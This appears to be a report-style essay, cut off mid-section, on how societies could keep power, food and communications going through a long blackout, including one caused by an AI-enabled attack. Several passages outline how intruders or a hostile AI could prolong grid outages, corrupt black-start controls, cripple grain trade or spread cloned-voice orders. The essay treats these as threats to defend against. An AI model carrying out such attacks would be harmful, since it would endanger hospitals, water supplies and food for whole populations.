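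The clearest cause of a long outage is damage to large transformers, which change the voltage as electricity moves between power stations, long-distance lines and towns. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, report that replacing one can take months or even years. They describe a 2013 attack in which gunfire disabled 17 transformers at a substation supplying Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. Operators avoided a major blackout by sending power along other routes, which would not have been possible if attackers had hit many substations on the same night.

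Hackers can also destroy machines. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In a 2007 test, US government engineers destroyed a diesel generator using only digital commands. But grids have protective devices that disconnect equipment before it burns out, and no known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a region. To do that, an AI system or its users would have to defeat those devices at many sites, or combine the intrusion with physical attacks. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that a powerful attacker could use drones for the physical attacks.

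A failed restart can also prolong a blackout. During a black start, engineers reconnect customers in small blocks as each power station comes back, keeping supply and demand closely matched at every step. If a block draws more power than expected, the restarted section can collapse and the engineers have to begin again. Meanwhile, the batteries that run switches and instruments in the substations are draining, typically within hours. Only a small share of power stations can start without outside power, so an intruder who corrupted the controls at those stations could cause a long delay.

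AI might make the most difference in repeated attacks. An intruder who remains in the network can cause another blackout soon after engineers end the first. According to *What is FORTRESS?* (Cook, 2026), US intelligence agencies have warned that China was trying to place hackers inside American power and water systems, ready for use in a war. Frenos' founder told Sabin that an AI system could map such a network without stopping for sleep or meals. But each attack gives defenders evidence about how the intruder got in. They can disconnect the industrial network from the outside world and operate equipment by hand, as the Ukrainians did, though this is slow and needs many trained people.

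The last cause is dependence on other services that need electricity themselves. Repair crews coordinate by phone, and many mobile masts have batteries for only a few hours. Filling stations, refineries and some gas pipelines also need power. Denkenberger and colleagues describe how a long blackout could stop phones, water supplies and fuel extraction, and then deliveries of spare parts for repairing the grid. Beyond a certain point, restarting the grid requires fuel that the industry cannot supply until the grid is running again.

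On the available evidence, an AI-assisted attack could plausibly cut power to a region for hours or days. An outage of weeks would require lasting access or damage at many sites. To keep a very large area without power for months, attackers would have to destroy a huge number of transformers or keep defeating repairs, and no cyberattack has come close to doing either. Nobody has published a reliable probability for this case.

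### Backup power, from diesel to wood gas

The figures in this table are typical magnitudes, and individual systems differ widely.

| Option | Power | Duration | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | A few kilowatts for a house; 1,000 or more for a hospital | Days on stored fuel | Deliveries, neglected maintenance, breakdown during long runs |
| Batteries | About 5 kilowatts for a house; thousands for a grid battery | Hours | They need something to recharge them |
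| Microgrids with solar panels and batteries | From one building to a small town | Months or years, with less power in winter | Control software; high cost |
| Wood gas from vehicle engines | Roughly 5 to 20 kilowatts each | As long as wood and engines last | Poisonous gas, tar, constant labour |
| Manual operation | None of its own; restores the grid's power | As long as crews can keep going | Too few trained staff; equipment with no hand controls |

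The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, recommends building microgrids with a mixture of solar panels, storage and on-site generators, so that if one source fails, the others can still supply power. Solar panels alone often don't supply power in a blackout, because most household systems switch off when the grid fails, to protect people repairing the lines, unless the owner has bought equipment that lets them run separately. Home batteries can also be vulnerable to remote control. If a manufacturer can update thousands of them over the internet, an intruder in its network might be able to disable them all, which would be a common-mode failure.

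Wood gas is the option with the closest ties to nuclear winter research. It contains carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on it during the Second World War. *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes* (Williams, Croft et al., 2025), which ALLFED lists, examined whether modified cars and vans could generate electricity for critical services after infrastructure is lost.

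A small wood-gas generator uses about 1 kilogram of dry wood per kilowatt-hour, so one car engine producing 10 kilowatts around the clock would need roughly 240 kilograms a day. Ten kilowatts could run the lights, refrigerators and a water pump at a village clinic. A month of continuous use would put as many hours on the engine as driving 36,000 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, so mechanics would have to keep replacing parts. The gas is also deadly in a closed space.

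Wood gas has a large advantage over diesel in a long blackout because the fuel comes from nearby. It would also be more useful after a cyberattack than after an electromagnetic pulse. Denkenberger and colleagues warn that in the worst pulse scenario all unshielded electronics would fail, and modern engines depend on electronics. After a cyberattack on the grid, the cars should still start. But people would need the designs, the metal parts and some practice before the blackout, and few have them.

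### How long a hospital's fuel lasts

Suppose a hospital uses 800 kilowatts on average and stores 20,000 litres of diesel. A large generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour.

800 × 0.27 × 24 ≈ 5,200 litres a day

20,000 ÷ 5,200 ≈ 3.9 days

If managers postpone planned operations, close outpatient clinics and turn down the air conditioning, they might halve the load and make the stored fuel last about a week. To run for 90 days at full load, the hospital would need about 467,000 litres, more than 23 times what it stores, or a delivery of 15,000 litres about every three days. Those deliveries are easy to arrange when one city has lost power, but much harder when every hospital, water plant and telephone exchange in the country needs the same tankers. Wood gas could not replace this fuel, since the hospital would need 80 car engines running on gas from 19 tonnes of wood a day.

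Once a hospital's generators run out of fuel, ventilators and drug pumps have only minutes or hours of battery power. Surgeons can no longer operate safely. Scanners, laboratories, lifts and refrigerators stop, and staff have to move patients to another hospital, which may also have no power. A hospital can also have fuel on site but be unable to pump it to the generators. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's Bellevue Hospital in 2012, it disabled the fuel pumps in the basement. People carried diesel up 13 floors by hand, but the hospital still had to evacuate.

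The hospital also needs water, and the local water plant has its own fuel tank. When that fuel runs out, raised storage tanks may keep up the pressure for about a day. Then taps and fire hydrants run dry, dirty groundwater can seep into the empty pipes, and sewage backs up where pumps normally lift it. So a hospital with a week of diesel may have to close after three days because the water plant stored less fuel. A government with limited fuel should therefore probably send some of the first tankers to the water plants.

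### Pulses, solar storms and intruders

Research on long blackouts grew largely out of concern about electromagnetic pulses and solar storms, and much of the equipment researchers recommend is meant to deal with physical damage. A solar storm drives slowly changing currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. An electromagnetic pulse does the same and also burns out small circuits. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that hardening the grid against both would cost roughly $20 billion in the US and around $100 billion worldwide. They expect protection against cyberattacks to cost even more.

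After an intrusion, most hardware still works, but operators can't trust it. Shielding a computer doesn't stop it from running an attacker's commands. To recover, operators need clean copies of their software and settings stored offline, spare controllers to load them onto, and switches they can work by hand.

| Measure | Electromagnetic pulse | Solar storm | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded electronics | Large benefit | Little benefit | None |
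| Devices that block currents in long lines | Some benefit | Large benefit | None |
| Spare transformers | Useful | Useful | Useful only if attackers destroy transformers |
| Clean software copies | Useful if computers survive | Rarely needed | Large benefit |
| Manual controls | Useful | Useful | Large benefit |
| Separate microgrids | Need shielding | Useful | Useful if they share no controls with the main grid |

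A backup copy may not be clean, because an intruder may have been present for months before anyone made it. Restored software also has the same weakness that let the intruder in, so operators must find and close that weakness before they reconnect, or the attacker can return. Sabin notes that many utilities are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems risks interrupting service. A solar storm also differs from an attack because it ends by itself and satellites usually give at least some warning.

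Manual controls and microgrids help in all three cases, so they are the safest choices for a country unsure which disaster to expect. If the main concern is AI, clean copies of software and practice running the grid by hand matter more than shielding. Much of the spending already planned to protect against electromagnetic pulses would do little against an intruder.

### Ninety days of power at military bases

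The United States has begun planning for much longer outages at its military bases. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced FORTRESS (Federal Operations for Resilience, Troop Resources, Energy, Supply and Survivability). *Pentagon memo outlines plan to operationalize new ‘FORTRESS America’ program office* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise that every major base in the country will generate its own power "independent of the civilian grid", and will still have electricity if an adversary takes down the grid by cyberattack or sabotage. Cook cites reports that all major bases in the continental United States will have to operate for at least 90 days without outside support, with their own electricity, fuel, water and communications. They may use portable nuclear reactors, large batteries and microgrids.

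This is a big step up from current practice. The Department of War's budget document *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* includes a microgrid designed to supply power for at least 14 days. The hospital example suggests that diesel becomes impractical well before 90 days, which helps explain the interest in reactors. *Map shows US military bases preparing for major power outages* (Skinner, 2026) lists five bases where the Army plans to install small reactors under a separate programme called Janus. The Army has also invited private companies to develop, finance and operate independent power supplies for key bases (*Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*, U.S. Army, 2026).

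Ordinary storms have already exposed the weakness that FORTRESS is meant to fix. According to the Atlantic Council, 12 of the 15 military installations in Texas lost power for several days during a winter storm in February 2021. A week after a typhoon hit Guam in 2023, the local utility had restored electricity to only about a quarter of the island, and Andersen Air Force Base flew supply and evacuation missions using its own generators and stored fuel. Drawing on 26 interviews, the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, argues that the underlying problem is that bases depend on commercial power companies and nobody has clear authority to make sure the supply is resilient.

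FORTRESS is still a plan. Cook found no clear cost or completion date, and a senior defence official has conceded that parts could take years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called some of its goals "extremely ambitious". *Pentagon Launches FORTRESS Initiative to Make Major U.S. Bases Self-Sufficient*, in Defense News, reports that officials are assessing about 500 installations and have not announced a deadline.

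Against an AI-enabled attack, the security of the new systems' controls will matter as much as the amount of power they produce, because an intruder who could reach a base's microgrid could shut it down together with the public grid. Vincent lists the security of industrial control systems among the programme's aims. The Department of the Air Force already runs exercises to prepare bases for cyberattacks and other non-physical attacks. These exercises are a cheap way to find out whether a generator will start and whether its controls depend on an internet connection.

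Even if a base had its own power, many of its staff live off base and would need water, food and fuel in towns without electricity. Cook quotes Ravi Chaudhary, a former senior Air Force energy official, who expects adversaries to choose the softest targets, such as public works, over military ones. Civilian plans are far more modest than the military's. *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) compares FORTRESS with a British campaign that asks families to store food and water, which Skinner describes as preparation for short disruptions. Many hospitals and water plants have fuel for only a few days. Larger fuel tanks, agreed fuel deliveries and manual controls at those sites would protect many more people than reactors at bases, and could be in place much sooner.

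## Feeding people when electricity and industry fail

In a long blackout, farmers would lose fuel, fertiliser, pumps and the means of getting food to buyers, at different speeds. *Eight ways to feed ourselves if rogue AI destroys modern agriculture* (Pearce, 2026) sets out the likely order of these losses in an attack by a hostile AI system. Joshua Pearce, a professor at Western University in Canada, has worked on emergency food for more than a decade. The Conversation published his article on 7 October 2026, and the Danish outlet Økologisk Nu reproduced it as *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026).

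The article is a short opinion piece, so its figures need checking against research. That research is only partly independent of the article, because Pearce and researchers from ALLFED wrote much of it. The record of attacks on grids doesn't support Pearce's claim that a long grid failure would be a straightforward way for an AI to eliminate humanity. Denkenberger and colleagues, in a paper that Pearce co-wrote, also thought a loss of industry unlikely to cause human extinction directly. The article is more useful as an account of what would happen if the power stayed off.

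### From the first hours to the next harvest

Animals in closed sheds would die first. Many pig and poultry farms rely on electric fans, and Pearce expects deaths within hours once the fans stop in hot weather. Automatic feeders and drinkers would stop too. European Union rules require farms that depend on mechanical ventilation to have a backup and an alarm, so many sheds there would stay ventilated until the generator ran out of diesel.

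In a blackout of months, losing these animals would reduce the food supply less than it seems. Chickens need about 8 calories of feed per calorie of food they provide, and cattle more than 30, according to García Martínez and colleagues. The saved feed would soon feed more people than the lost meat would have, provided someone got it to them. But much of the meat would rot, because slaughterhouses and cold stores would also have stopped. Milk, fresh meat and vegetables already in the shops would spoil within days.

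Pearce expects tractors to run for only days to weeks, depending on how much fuel farmers keep, because the pumps at depots and filling stations are electric. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, assume tractors would run for about a year. They cite an estimate that the world holds diesel equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil above ground, while farming uses 111 million tonnes a year. Both could be right, since the diesel exists but much of it sits in tanks whose pumps need electricity. A hand pump, or a small generator wired to a depot, could keep tractors running for many months instead of weeks, and few preparations would cost less. A full year is optimistic, though, because Moersdorf and colleagues give the diesel to farms and leave petrol for essential transport, but most lorries burn diesel, as do the generators at hospitals and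 water plants.

Irrigation would fail wherever pumps lift the water. Irrigated land makes up about 20% of the world's cultivated land and produces 40% of the world's food. Fields watered by rain or gravity would be unaffected.

Damp grain could go mouldy and become poisonous after harvest. Losses would depend on the crop and the weather. Wheat from a dry summer needs little drying, but farmers in cool regions often harvest maize too wet to store and dry it with heated air and electric fans. They could instead dry it on the cob in slatted outdoor cribs, as farmers did before they had electric fans, but they would have to build these before the first autumn without power.

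Nitrogen would run short in the next growing season. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from air and natural gas, and Pearce says it feeds about half the world's population. He expects yields on depleted soils to fall by 30% to 50% without it. Using a statistical model, Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that losing nitrogen fertiliser would cut wheat yields by at most 45%, but that figure compares the most heavily fertilised fields with fields that receive none. An average field would lose less, and soya beans, which take nitrogen from the air, would lose almost nothing. Pearce's range is probably too high as a world average, because it is about the same as Moersdorf and colleagues' estimate for losing fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and pumped irrigation together.

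Mills, packing plants, railway signals and card payments need electricity too, so food could be stuck in the countryside while people in cities went hungry. These failures would begin on the first day and might do more harm in the early weeks than any problems on farms. An outage lasting a few hours would barely reach the first stage of Pearce's sequence, and fertiliser would become a problem only if factories stayed shut until the next sowing.

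### How far harvests would fall

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the effect on wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and compared the yield in each cell with its use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Cells where farmers use few of these inputs show roughly what others might yield without them. The model also allows for climate and soil. In simplified notation:

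ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

Because of the logarithm, each input multiplies the yield by a factor. The researchers fitted the equation to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. It predicted maize best and soya beans worst, but the researchers considered the fit good for all four crops.

They then reduced the inputs in two steps. In the first year, tractors still have diesel, and farmers share leftover fertiliser and pesticide equal to roughly a tenth of normal use, but pumped irrigation stops at once. From the second year, all the stocks are gone, and the only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle. This supplies about 8 kilograms per hectare, a small fraction of what intensive farms apply.

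| Crop or region | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |
| Africa | about 26% | about 26% |
| Asia | about 32% | about 32% |
| Europe and South America | about 25% | 44% |
| North America and Oceania | about 30% | 48% |

(The regional rows combine all four crops. The figures for Africa and Asia are averages over both periods, which differed little.)

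Yields fall most where farming is most industrialised. Parts of central Europe could lose 75% of their yield, while many African farmers use so little fertiliser and machinery that they would lose less. The review by García Martínez and colleagues gives a wheat loss of 37% without any industrial inputs, but that matches the original study's figure for the first year, when some stocks of those inputs remain.

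Actual losses would probably be larger. The model leaves out seed supply, crop varieties and whether farmers know how to work without machines, because no worldwide data were good enough. It also doesn't account for how inputs depend on each other. For example, fertiliser does little good on a field that has dried out. Some results are plainly wrong, such as a rise of more than 10% in rice yields without pesticides. Data for Africa are sparse, and the model tends to overestimate low yields, so the mild losses it predicts there are among its less reliable results. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the overall fall at 60%.

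By contrast, the assumption that diesel irrigation pumps stop in the first year along with the electric ones is too pessimistic, since tractors still have fuel. A government could keep some of the diesel pumps running, which might be a good use of fuel because losing irrigation can cut maize yields by as much as 40%.

The study also assumes that industry fails everywhere at the same time. An AI-enabled attack on one continent would leave factories elsewhere able to send fertiliser and spare parts. Such an attack could still cause hunger far away if it hit the United States or central Europe, because other countries depend on exports from those places.

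### Trade when every exporter has less to sell

Jehn and colleagues applied the later-year yield losses to 2022 trade in each crop. In this scenario, most countries lost 20% to 30% of their wheat imports, but some in Africa and Europe lost 40% to 60%. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt lost the most wheat by weight. The typical loss was 20% to 30% for rice imports and 20% to 40% for soya bean imports.

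After infrastructure loss, most trading partnerships survived because exports from all the exporting countries fell together. Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, Ireland, Iran and Senegal, moved to an entirely different group of wheat-trading partners. In the reduced-sunlight scenario, nearly half of all countries changed groups to some extent. Russia kept much of its wheat harvest after infrastructure loss because its farmers rely less on fertiliser. A grain agreement with Russia or Canada would be much more useful in a blackout than in a nuclear winter, when cold would ruin their harvests.

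These results qualify Pearce's claim that self-sufficient, rain-fed regions such as Africa would fare better than North America. African farmers might keep about three-quarters of their yields while African cities might lose half of their imported wheat. North America would lose a larger share of a much larger harvest. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the maize the United States turned into fuel in 2022 held enough calories for about 600 million people. If that crop shrank by 48%, it could still feed about 310 million, nearly the whole US population. Americans would have enough calories, but most of the grain would be far from the cities and would need milling.

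The import losses are best read as a minimum because the trade model leaves out the loss of transport and fuel, which Jehn and colleagues say could make infrastructure loss more catastrophic than sunlight loss. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that long-distance trade largely stops. If it did, a country that imports half its grain would lose that half, however good yields were abroad. One proposed remedy is to fit cargo ships with sails, but shipyards need power to do this, so owners would have to convert some ships beforehand.

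An attacker could disrupt trade more by choosing targets carefully. When Jehn and colleagues removed countries from their wheat network at random, it weakened slowly, but when they removed the most active exporters first, it collapsed after 10% to 20% of them were gone. A capable AI system, or people using one, could cause this kind of damage without a global blackout, perhaps just by disabling the ports and rail terminals of a few large exporters. Paper shipping documents and hand-operated loading equipment would offer some protection.

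### Which nuclear-winter foods still work

In a long blackout, the foods researchers propose for nuclear winter help only if people can produce them with little electricity or industry.

| Measure | Use when power and industry fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting feed and biofuel crops | High | The grain already exists, but people must move, grind and cook it |
| Rationing and wasting less | High | Officials can run it on paper |
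| Cattle and sheep on grass and straw | Good | They eat what people can't, and cattle can pull ploughs |
| Leaf protein | Good in villages | It needs little more than a hand press and a fire |
| Seaweed | Limited to some coasts | Rope factories would stop |
| Simple greenhouses | Existing ones only | Nobody could make more plastic sheet |
| Moving cold-tolerant crops to the tropics | None | The climate has not cooled |
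| Sugar from plant fibre | Almost none | Converted paper mills need power and enzymes |
| Protein from gas-fed bacteria | Almost none | The tanks need steady power, gas and ammonia |

The industrial foods could still help if a factory had its own power and raw materials, or if the blackout did not reach the country where it stood. Pearce describes protein from natural gas and food made from plastic as a last line of defence, but does not explain how such plants would run in the blackout he describes. A summary of *Food Without Agriculture* by García Martínez and colleagues lists climate shocks, biological threats, sunlight loss and trade restrictions as the dangers these foods address, but not a loss of power.

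Redirected feed is the largest source of calories, and Pearce says people could start using it on the first day, but turning the grain into meals would take longer. Soya beans need thorough cooking before people can digest them properly. People who live mainly on maize can develop a vitamin deficiency unless they treat the grain with lime or wood ash. Hand mills would matter in the first weeks, though people can also boil whole wheat. Governments could stock mills and print cooking instructions at very little cost.

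Some of Pearce's other measures would contribute less than his list suggests. Sailing boats could catch fish without fuel, but fisheries supply under 2% of the world's calories. He also says the crops used to make alcohol in the United States could feed 425 million people a year. That would take about 90 million tonnes of grain, equal to roughly 70% of the maize that Americans turned into fuel ethanol in 2022. The figure looks far too high for beer and spirits alone. If it includes fuel ethanol, banning alcohol and halting biofuels, which he lists as separate steps, would release much of the same grain.

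Gardens are worth planting but would supply only a little food. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare. A person who needs 2,100 kilocalories a day would eat about 0.6 kilograms of dry grain a day, or 219 kilograms a year. Growing that much at pre-industrial yields takes nearly 1,700 square metres, so a 200-square-metre lawn would feed one person for about six weeks. Pearce presents garden soya beans mainly as a source of protein, and they would be more useful for that than for calories.

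### Farming without engines or fertiliser

Once the diesel ran out, farmers would need animals to pull ploughs and carts. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one animal can work 5 hectares. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so farmers would need around 300 million working cattle, about a fifth of the 1.44 billion alive in 2014. The researchers warn that modern cattle, bred for meat and milk, may be much weaker than traditional draught animals. If each could work only 2 hectares, farmers would need about half of the world's cattle.

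Keeping cattle to pull ploughs and carts conflicts with the advice to slaughter livestock quickly so that people can eat their feed. Governments would have to tell farmers early which cattle to keep. Those animals would need training, and somebody would have to make the yokes, ploughs and carts. Countries where farmers still plough with oxen have these skills, while Europe and North America have few people who could teach them. If tractors kept running for the first year, people could use that year to prepare.

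Seed supply is another weak point. Most maize farmers plant hybrids, which grow very well for one season but produce uneven, lower-yielding offspring, so farmers buy new seed each year. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there may not be enough seed of traditional varieties to plant all of today's cropland. Wheat and soya bean farmers can usually save seed from their own harvest without losing much yield. A reserve of non-hybrid maize seed would be small compared with a food reserve, because a maize harvest can weigh hundreds of times as much as the seed planted.

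Beans, peas and other legumes could partly replace nitrogen fertiliser. Pearce recommends planting far more of them, as do Denkenberger and colleagues. Soya bean yields fall by 15% in the first year of the crop model, the smallest fall of any crop. Legumes usually produce fewer calories per hectare than maize, so farmers would rotate the two. Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest potatoes, yams and sweet potatoes, which produce many calories per hectare and don't need milling.

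Hand tools receive little attention in this research. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people could make and distribute enough of them, and list the speed of production as a topic for future study. Without enough tools, yields would fall further.

The experts disagree about how many people such farming could support. Pearce says that manual and animal power could feed only a fraction of today's population. Denkenberger and colleagues say that pre-industrial yields could feed everyone. A rough calculation shows how close the balance is:

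- Production: 1.3 tonnes × 1.5 billion hectares ≈ 1.95 billion tonnes
- Need: 8.2 billion people × 219 kilograms ≈ 1.8 billion tonnes

There would be just enough food if people ate nearly all of it and it reached everyone. Saving seed for planting and losing the usual share to mice and mould would use up the margin. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that many people would not be near the food, and suggest expanding cropland and growing more food close to where people live. On these figures, their claim describes what the land could produce, and Pearce's claim is the better guide to what would happen without preparation.

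### How long the grain would last

A simple calculation can combine food stocks, redirected crops and smaller harvests. Suppose a normal year's crops contain 100 units of calories. If eating all of them would raise the available calories by about 70%, people now receive about 59 units (100 ÷ 1.7), including what comes back as meat, milk and eggs. Stocks for six months therefore contain about 29 units. Six months is towards the upper end of the range of four to seven months that Moersdorf and colleagues cite.

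To be cautious about yields, suppose that every crop falls by as much as the worst-affected one: 37% in the first year and 48% after that. If people ate the whole harvest, the sum would be:

- First year: 63 − 59 = 4 units to spare, which raises the stocks to 33
- Later years: 59 − 52 = 7 units short each year
- 33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.7 more years

The stocks would last almost six years. But if people kept using the usual share of crops for animal feed and fuel, the harvest would provide only 37 units of food in the first year and 31 in the second, and the stocks would run out after about 15 months.

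| Response and yields | When stocks run out |
|---|---|
| No redirection; yields down 37%, then 48% | After about 15 months |
| Half the feed and fuel crops reach people; same yields | After just over 2 years |
| All of them reach people; yields down 37%, then 60% | After less than 3 years |
| All of them reach people; yields down 37%, then 48% | After almost 6 years |

Redirecting crops would help more than any plausible increase in stocks. Without redirection, doubling stocks to a year's supply would delay the shortage by only about another year. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everyone can draw on a single world food supply. It also ignores the grain needed for seed, which could take nearly a tenth of a wheat crop at half of today's yields. However, it assumes that people keep eating and wasting as much as they do now, so rationing would make the food last longer.

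Food supplies would also depend on when the blackout began. Barns would be full just after harvest, but shortly before it, little would be in store and the ripe crops would still be in the field. The most urgent job then would be getting diesel to combine harvesters.

### Three days in the cupboard, months in the silo

In 2026 the British government advised households to keep three days of supplies. That is reasonable for a blackout of hours or a few days. In a longer one, officials would have three days to start moving grain from farms and ports into cities, mill it and hand it out without electronic payments. Few countries could do that without practice. Germany recommends ten days of food, which would give officials a more realistic amount of time.

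Three days of dry grain weighs less than 2 kilograms per person, and three months' worth weighs about 54 kilograms. Many families could store that much, though poorer ones might struggle to pay for it or find the space. Families would also need water and a way to cook without mains gas or electricity. Tinned food costs more, but most of it can be eaten without cooking or adding water.

National reserves vary widely. Switzerland requires companies to hold three to four months of staples, and Finland keeps more than six months of grain. Britain closed its Cold War food stores in the 1990s and relies on commercial supply chains. By most estimates, China holds about half of the world's stored grain, so the global average of six months is a poor guide to what any other country could use.

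A reserve lasts much longer when it fills a gap in the harvest than when it has to feed everyone on its own. In the best case in the table, food falls about 12% short of today's supply each year after the first. Four months of staples would fill that gap for nearly three years if the country's farms did as well as the world average and the country redirected all its animal feed to people. Without that redirection, the same reserve would run out before the end of the first year.

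Most food reserves are meant for smaller shocks. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 1961 and 2023, a typical country's worst harvest was about 30% below normal, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5% were rare, so a country with a failed harvest could nearly always buy food from others. That would be much harder if harvests fell everywhere at once and ships lacked fuel.

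Storing several years of food would make much of this planning unnecessary, but Denkenberger and colleagues reject it as too expensive. The stockpile would take years to build, and buying so much grain would raise prices and leave more people hungry now. Jehn, in *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, recommends that governments include a continent-wide blackout in their national risk assessments, agree emergency trade rules in advance and pay for trials of foods that need little fertiliser. A trial of redirecting animal feed to people would be just as useful. A county or province could spend a week, with the mains switched off, trying to move grain from a feed store to a town, grind it and distribute it using paper ration cards.

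## Emergency communications when the internet and phone networks fail or cannot be trusted

Officials trying to move grain without mains electricity would also need a way to tell people about it. Phone and internet networks could fail, as they would after a nuclear war or some days into a blackout. They could also work normally but carry false messages, such as an order in a minister's cloned voice to close the grain stores. AI makes such messages more likely because software can now imitate a particular person's voice, answer questions in real time and do so on thousands of calls at once.

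Equipment bought in case phone and internet networks fail may not protect against false messages. A shortwave transmitter can replace a broken phone system, but anyone else with a transmitter can use the same frequency. In August 2023, saboteurs stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland by transmitting the railway's emergency-stop signal, three tones that any suitable radio could produce, even though the railway's own radios were working. A foolproof way of checking messages also doesn't help a town that can't receive them.

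False messages are harder to correct when the internet and phone networks are down. In March 2022, hackers posted a fabricated video on a Ukrainian news channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky published a denial the same day. In a long blackout, a better forgery could spread by radio and word of mouth for days before a denial reached people.

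### Three recent failures

On 8 July 2026 Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, had a nationwide outage. Telecompaper's *Telstra outage exposed years of weaknesses in network timing, audit finds* attributes it to a timing server in Melbourne that sent out a wrong date, which spread through the core of the mobile network. Michael West Media's *A year of woe at the telco* (2026) reports that trains stopped and business transactions timed out. Most calls and data were working again by mid-morning, but according to Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved*, the same software defect kept blocking some calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, until the next day. Rohan Pearce reports in *CommsDay Story of the Week* that engineers cleared the last faults on 11 July.

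Rival networks prevented much of the possible harm. They carried about 3,200 more emergency calls from Telstra customers than usual, Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, said in her *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry* opening statement. Staff checked on 611 callers, and Brady said she knew of no life-threatening outcomes. A blackout or an attack that disabled every operator would remove that backup. SA Police's *Telstra outage* (2026) told people to find another phone or go to their neighbours, and to check Telstra's website for updates, but some of those affected could not open it.

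A failure at Optus, a rival operator, in September 2025 had worse consequences, although most of its network kept running. A firewall upgrade blocked emergency calls. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that the company remained largely unaware of the problem for about 13 hours, until a customer and then the police contacted it. SBS News' *Optus confirms three deaths after triple-zero calls blocked during network outage* reports deaths in three households that had tried to call emergency services, though the failed calls did not necessarily cause them.

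Optus also sent confusing warnings to Telstra, which runs the emergency call centre. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* describes two text messages that arrived a second apart. In the first, Optus reported a problem and said checks on callers were starting. In the second, it said the problem was over and had affected only about ten calls, when the real number was in the hundreds. Both messages really came from Optus, so verifying the sender would not have helped.

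Satellite internet does not rely on local cables or masts, but its users depend on one company. In July 2025 a software fault cut off Starlink, run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, worldwide for about two and a half hours. In October 2026 Ukraine's military abruptly lost some Starlink services, which disrupted its missions, and then had slow connections for a time. Musk said Ukraine had broken the terms of service through a "loophole" that was now closed (Yildirim, 2026, *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*). Earlier that month he had said that Washington controlled the speeds (Jewett, 2026, *Musk Says U.S. Government is in Control of Starlink Speeds*), so on either account the decision was made outside Ukraine.

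People outside a company often cannot tell whether an outage is an accident or an attack. Microsoft, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others had eight outages in six days in November 2026. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) includes a coordinated attack and faster software changes among the possible explanations. An emergency plan that starts only after someone has established the cause would start too late.

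### How shortwave reaches beyond the horizon

Shortwave radio, also called high frequency or HF, uses frequencies between 3 and 30 megahertz (MHz). Most radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them after tens of kilometres. Shortwave signals can go much further because of the ionosphere, a region of thin air far above the weather where sunlight knocks electrons off atoms.

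1. The transmitter sends a signal upwards at a shallow angle.
2. Free electrons in the ionosphere bend it back towards the ground, where it lands up to about 4,000 kilometres away. Places in between may hear nothing.
3. The ground or sea reflects the signal up again, and several of these hops can cross an ocean.

To reach nearby towns, an operator sends the signal almost straight up, and it comes down over an area several hundred kilometres wide. This works only at lower frequencies. A rough formula gives the limit:

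highest usable frequency ≈ f ÷ cos θ

Here f is the highest frequency that returns when sent straight up, and θ is the angle between the signal and the vertical where it meets the ionosphere. Suppose f is 7 MHz one afternoon. A signal to a distant country that meets the ionosphere at 70° could use frequencies up to about 20 MHz, while one to the next valley would have to stay below 7 MHz. After dark f usually falls, and a signal sent at the frequency that worked at noon may escape into space. Stations therefore need a timetable of day and night frequencies, and every listener should have a paper copy.

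Shortwave radio sends data slowly. In *Further and Safer*, Bloom (2025) explains that rules written for voice limit a standard channel to 3 kilohertz, compared with 20 or 40 megahertz for Wi-Fi. Bloom coordinates Rhizomatica, an organisation whose HERMES system sends compressed messages and files between remote villages by shortwave. At 300 bits per second, a page of 2,000 characters takes just under a minute to send, and a one-megabyte photograph takes more than seven hours. That speed is enough for ration orders, planting instructions and lists of missing people, but not for video.

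Armed forces keep shortwave radio in case damage disables their modern networks, and a civil government might want it for the same reason. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2024) points out that modern military networks become useless after enough damage. The US Air Force's *High Frequency Global Communications System (HFGCS)* (2026) lists the president and nuclear forces among the users of its shortwave network.

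A nuclear explosion high above the ground can damage electronics and disturb the ionosphere. Even a radio that still works might therefore receive nothing for hours, and operators should know this in advance so that they don't conclude that everyone else is dead.

### Other ways to get a message through

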